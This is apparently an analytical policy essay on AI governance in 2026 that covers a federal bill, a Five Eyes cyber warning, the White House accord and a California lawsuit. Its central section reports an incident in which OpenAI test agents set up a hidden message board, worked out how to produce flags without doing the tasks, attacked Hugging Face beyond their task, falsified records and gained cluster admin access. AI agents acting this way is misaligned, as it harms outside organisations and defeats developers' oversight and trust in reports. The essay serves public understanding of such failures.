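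Members of both parties in Congress introduced a broader proposal, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A new official in the Commerce Department would write rules, receive incident reports and license independent evaluators, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which PolicyRisk summarises as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

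The bill would also displace the state laws on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises its sponsors for leaving out whistleblower protections that were in an earlier proposal. Without them, an employee could report a danger to the government and be fired for it. This seems a serious gap, because much of what people know about Challenger came from engineers who had argued against the launch.

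In 2001 the US government did most to counter the threat abroad, where it already had the agencies and habits to deal with it. Something similar may be happening with AI. Officials act quickly when a problem looks familiar, such as foreigners getting hold of a weapon, and much more slowly when an American company can't fully control its own product.

### "The timeline is not years, it is months"

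The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries warned on 22 June 2026 that they expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. In the text published by the NSA, they wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". One reason was that AI shortens the time between someone finding a software flaw and someone exploiting it.

This warning was better than most because it gave a rough date, addressed people who could act on it, and included advice. But the agencies named no event that would prove them right or wrong. The best evidence for their view came less than three weeks later, when OpenAI's agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws in other organisations' software. No criminal was involved, so the episode supports what the agencies said about AI's abilities more than what they said about attackers.

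The acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Jen Easterly used to run, signed the agencies' call for company leaders to act. But Gizmodo reports that CISA lost a third of its staff after Trump took office in 2025, and that he has proposed cutting its budget by more than $250 million. CISA got full access to Mythos only in June, about two months after Anthropic announced the model. The cuts left the government with fewer people to act on its own warning, though they weren't a judgment about AI, since Trump had fallen out with CISA over the 2020 election.

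### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, an agent has to break into a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test with weaker safeguards than its public products have, but meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet.

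Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what went wrong. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they had to exploit didn't allow a break-in. Some of these agents found they could leave messages for each other in a service that OpenAI used to distribute software. About 1,200 agents ended up using this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

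Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. They wrongly concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the scoring worked. Some noted in their reasoning that this was outside their task but went ahead anyway. Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained falsified records of what an agent had done. The falsifications they found were small tests, and in the cases they saw, the agents' reasoning was about fooling the scoring program, not people.

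OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company had never set up the extra check and that the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

The agents acted against their developer's intentions on a large scale, which makes this much stronger evidence about loss of control than a laboratory test with simulated oversight. OpenAI could stop the agents once it noticed them, so this was not a full loss of control. But on 19 July, the day OpenAI noticed, some agents had just gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

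The investigators openly describe the limits of their work. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and agreed to seven questions, which did not include whether the company's safeguards had been adequate. OpenAI could also remove any information that wasn't public. The investigators spent six days at the company and had so much to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment, but they say some of their drafting decisions were affected by concern that a report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They stand by their findings. The 9/11 Commission, by contrast, did not need an invitation and could subpoena documents.

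OpenAI had warning signs beforehand, uncomfortably like the Phoenix memo. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the software service. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the board, and the tests resumed. OpenAI says that the leaders handling this problem had not understood the messages. By 8 July agents had set up a new board. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were behind it.

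### What followed the break-in

OpenAI itself did the most at first. It tightened the isolation of its tests, put more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning, paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It acted partly because of the break-in and partly because it had judged that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, which required a pause under its own policy. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

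OpenAI decided in advance what test result would make it stop, and it stopped when it got that result. This is some evidence that a company's written limits can work, although OpenAI also set the limit, ran the test and decided when to start again.

State governments responded before the federal government did much. A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, in an environment with flaws the models could exploit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered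 the public* (2026).

Bonta wants a judge to declare OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, order the company to change its practices and make it give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also asking for $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). Bonta said in a statement that the attack was one of 80 known incidents (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If a court counted each incident as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways, but an order to change its practices is likely to matter more than the penalty.

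Hindsight makes it easy to call an event "entirely foreseeable." Bonta points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, but nobody could predict from such a general warning that a particular test would go wrong in a particular week. The observation in late May is much better evidence, because it was specific and came beforehand. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. Anthropic's finding that its own models had breached real systems during tests supports that reply, but other companies' failures would not make OpenAI's precautions adequate.

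California had good financial reasons to leave OpenAI alone. AI companies there attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Governments that profit from an industry can evidently still take it to court, at least after something has gone wrong.

### The White House and the insiders' warnings

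Trump's first response to the insiders' warnings of September 2026 was dismissive. On 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development, Trump told reporters that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen". He accepted that some regulation might be needed but gave no details. He denied minimising the risks and said AI would be "more good than bad, but by a lot", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

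The next day Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI, as WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports. He also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference, and told him that "the whole thing is a hoax". Vice President JD Vance said he felt a "bit weird" about AI companies "begging the government to regulate them", according to Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026). He was milder in Black Enterprise's *Trump Condemns Warnings From AI Experts As A ‘Sick Conspiracy’* (2026), where he said that the administration wants to regulate AI "smartly".

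There were real arguments behind the insults, and the main one was competition with China. According to Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence". Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said that the country would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate. Scott Kupor, a senior official on the White House's AI task force, argued more carefully in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that there was "no magical kill switch" and that other countries would keep going if the United States slowed down.

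Competition with China is a strong argument against the United States halting alone for a long time, particularly if China is close behind. It is a much weaker argument against most other measures governments could take, because a company loses very little time by reporting a break-in to the government within a day or letting an outsider check its test environment. Poor security could even help China by making American companies' models easier to steal.

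When executives said they wanted to slow down, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told them to "go ahead" and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also suspected that they were more afraid of lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack than of harm to humanity.

Sacks is right that one company can pause, as OpenAI had just shown. But the executives were mostly worried about what their competitors would do, and an agreement among competitors is legally risky. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The companies may therefore need the government's permission after all, or at least a law defining what they can agree on.

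Finally, the administration argues that existing law is enough. Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and Kupor pointed to product liability. California's suit will be an early test of how far general laws reach. But these laws mostly work after harm has occurred, so they do little to address the fear that AI could kill everyone.

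### The accord and its deadlines

Two weeks after calling the danger from AI a hoax, Trump signed a one-page agreement about it, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's term for all AI.) The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia also signed, as did the president of OpenAI. The Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that Microsoft's chief executive came to the meeting but did not sign.

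Each company agreed to put four things in place:

1. controls to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they don't hack into systems "in unintended ways"
2. an internal team to check that the controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them too
4. an independent committee of the board to receive the results and see that any problems are fixed

The break-in at Hugging Face very probably influenced the accord's wording about hacking, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes. The accord also sets out who checks whom in more detail than the promises of 2023 did. Engineers could report an alarming test result to the board without going through the managers responsible for the product, an option Thiokol's engineers didn't have in 1986.

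Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means that no court will enforce it. Each company designs its own controls and finds its own auditor. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Tokyo Electric Power Company, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, also policed itself, even though it had a regulator.

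On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. At its first meeting it agreed to develop ways for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks. It did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. It also asked the president's science advisers for an assessment of the risks, which Sacks will help to oversee. The early-warning system is the most promising part, because the government has to receive reports before it can connect them. Kupor has said that officials won't simply wait for companies to say they have done their work, but he hasn't said what will happen to a company that doesn't report.

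The task force met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House then published dates, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

| Date | What the companies have agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor; announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls; "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

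These dates make the promises easier to check. By New Year, anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. It will take much longer to learn whether the auditors find anything, whether they are allowed to publish it, and whether a company will delay a profitable model because of their findings.

### When a small disaster leads to action

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Some people who want stricter rules have been counting on such an event to persuade governments. For that to work, people have to feel the harm while there is still time to act. It has to be sudden, or they will gradually get used to it, and surprising, or they will have no reason to change their minds. They also have to blame AI for it and conclude that AI needs restraint, and someone has to have a workable remedy ready.

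Several of these conditions conflict. A harm large enough for everyone to feel may leave governments too busy responding to it to do anything else. A pandemic started with AI's help would be that large, and investigators might take years to establish that AI had played a part, or might never do so. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. A series of smaller harms gives governments more time, but each one surprises people less than the last.

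Even when a shock leads governments to act, they may take the wrong kind of action. Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957, hurt nobody but badly frightened Americans. Within a year Congress put a great deal of money into science education, and politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that turned out not to exist. Americans had concluded that they needed to go faster. Trump reasons similarly about AI when he says that winning the race will help to deal with the risks. The Five Eyes agencies also advised companies to use more AI in their defences. This is sensible advice for a company, but it may disappoint people who hoped that cyberattacks would turn governments against AI.

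Sometimes a limited harm prompts a government to act, as a warning should. In May 2021 criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down, and drivers queued for petrol. Within three weeks the government had ordered pipeline operators to report cyberattacks, which it had previously only encouraged. The harm was obvious, and officials already knew what they wanted to require.

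Hugging Face fits this pattern only in part:

| Condition | The break-in of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| In time to act | Probably |
| People feel it | Hardly. The agents took limited private data, and the public noticed no disruption |
| Sudden | Yes, although the details came out over weeks |
| Surprising | Yes to many people; less so to researchers who had seen similar behaviour in tests |
| People blame AI | Partly. OpenAI blames misaligned models and weak safeguards; California blames OpenAI |
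| People want restraint | Some do; the president wants to go faster |
| A remedy is ready | Yes, in the FRONTIER Act and the state laws |

The break-in did too little harm to have the effect the petrol queues had. A remedy was ready, but mostly for other reasons. The FRONTIER Act came before the House two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, but two of the bill's sponsors had already published a draft of similar rules, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes. Congress was still considering the bill in late October.

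Bonta said that stories about the attack had "evoked science fiction fantasies" and that the real cause was a company that put growth before safety. If he is right, better security and management should prevent a repeat. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think that stronger security alone won't be enough as agents become more capable. Both explanations can be true, but a government that accepts only Bonta's will regulate test environments and leave the behaviour of the models to the companies.

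Someone who thinks the danger is modest could reasonably say that the response has been about right. Nobody was hurt, OpenAI changed its procedures, a state went to court and six companies promised audits. Whether that is enough depends on what the agents would have done if they had been more capable or had found a more harmful way to reach their goal. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this because it was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. California's lawyers can ask a court to make OpenAI hand over its records, but no government has yet announced that it will test what such agents would do.
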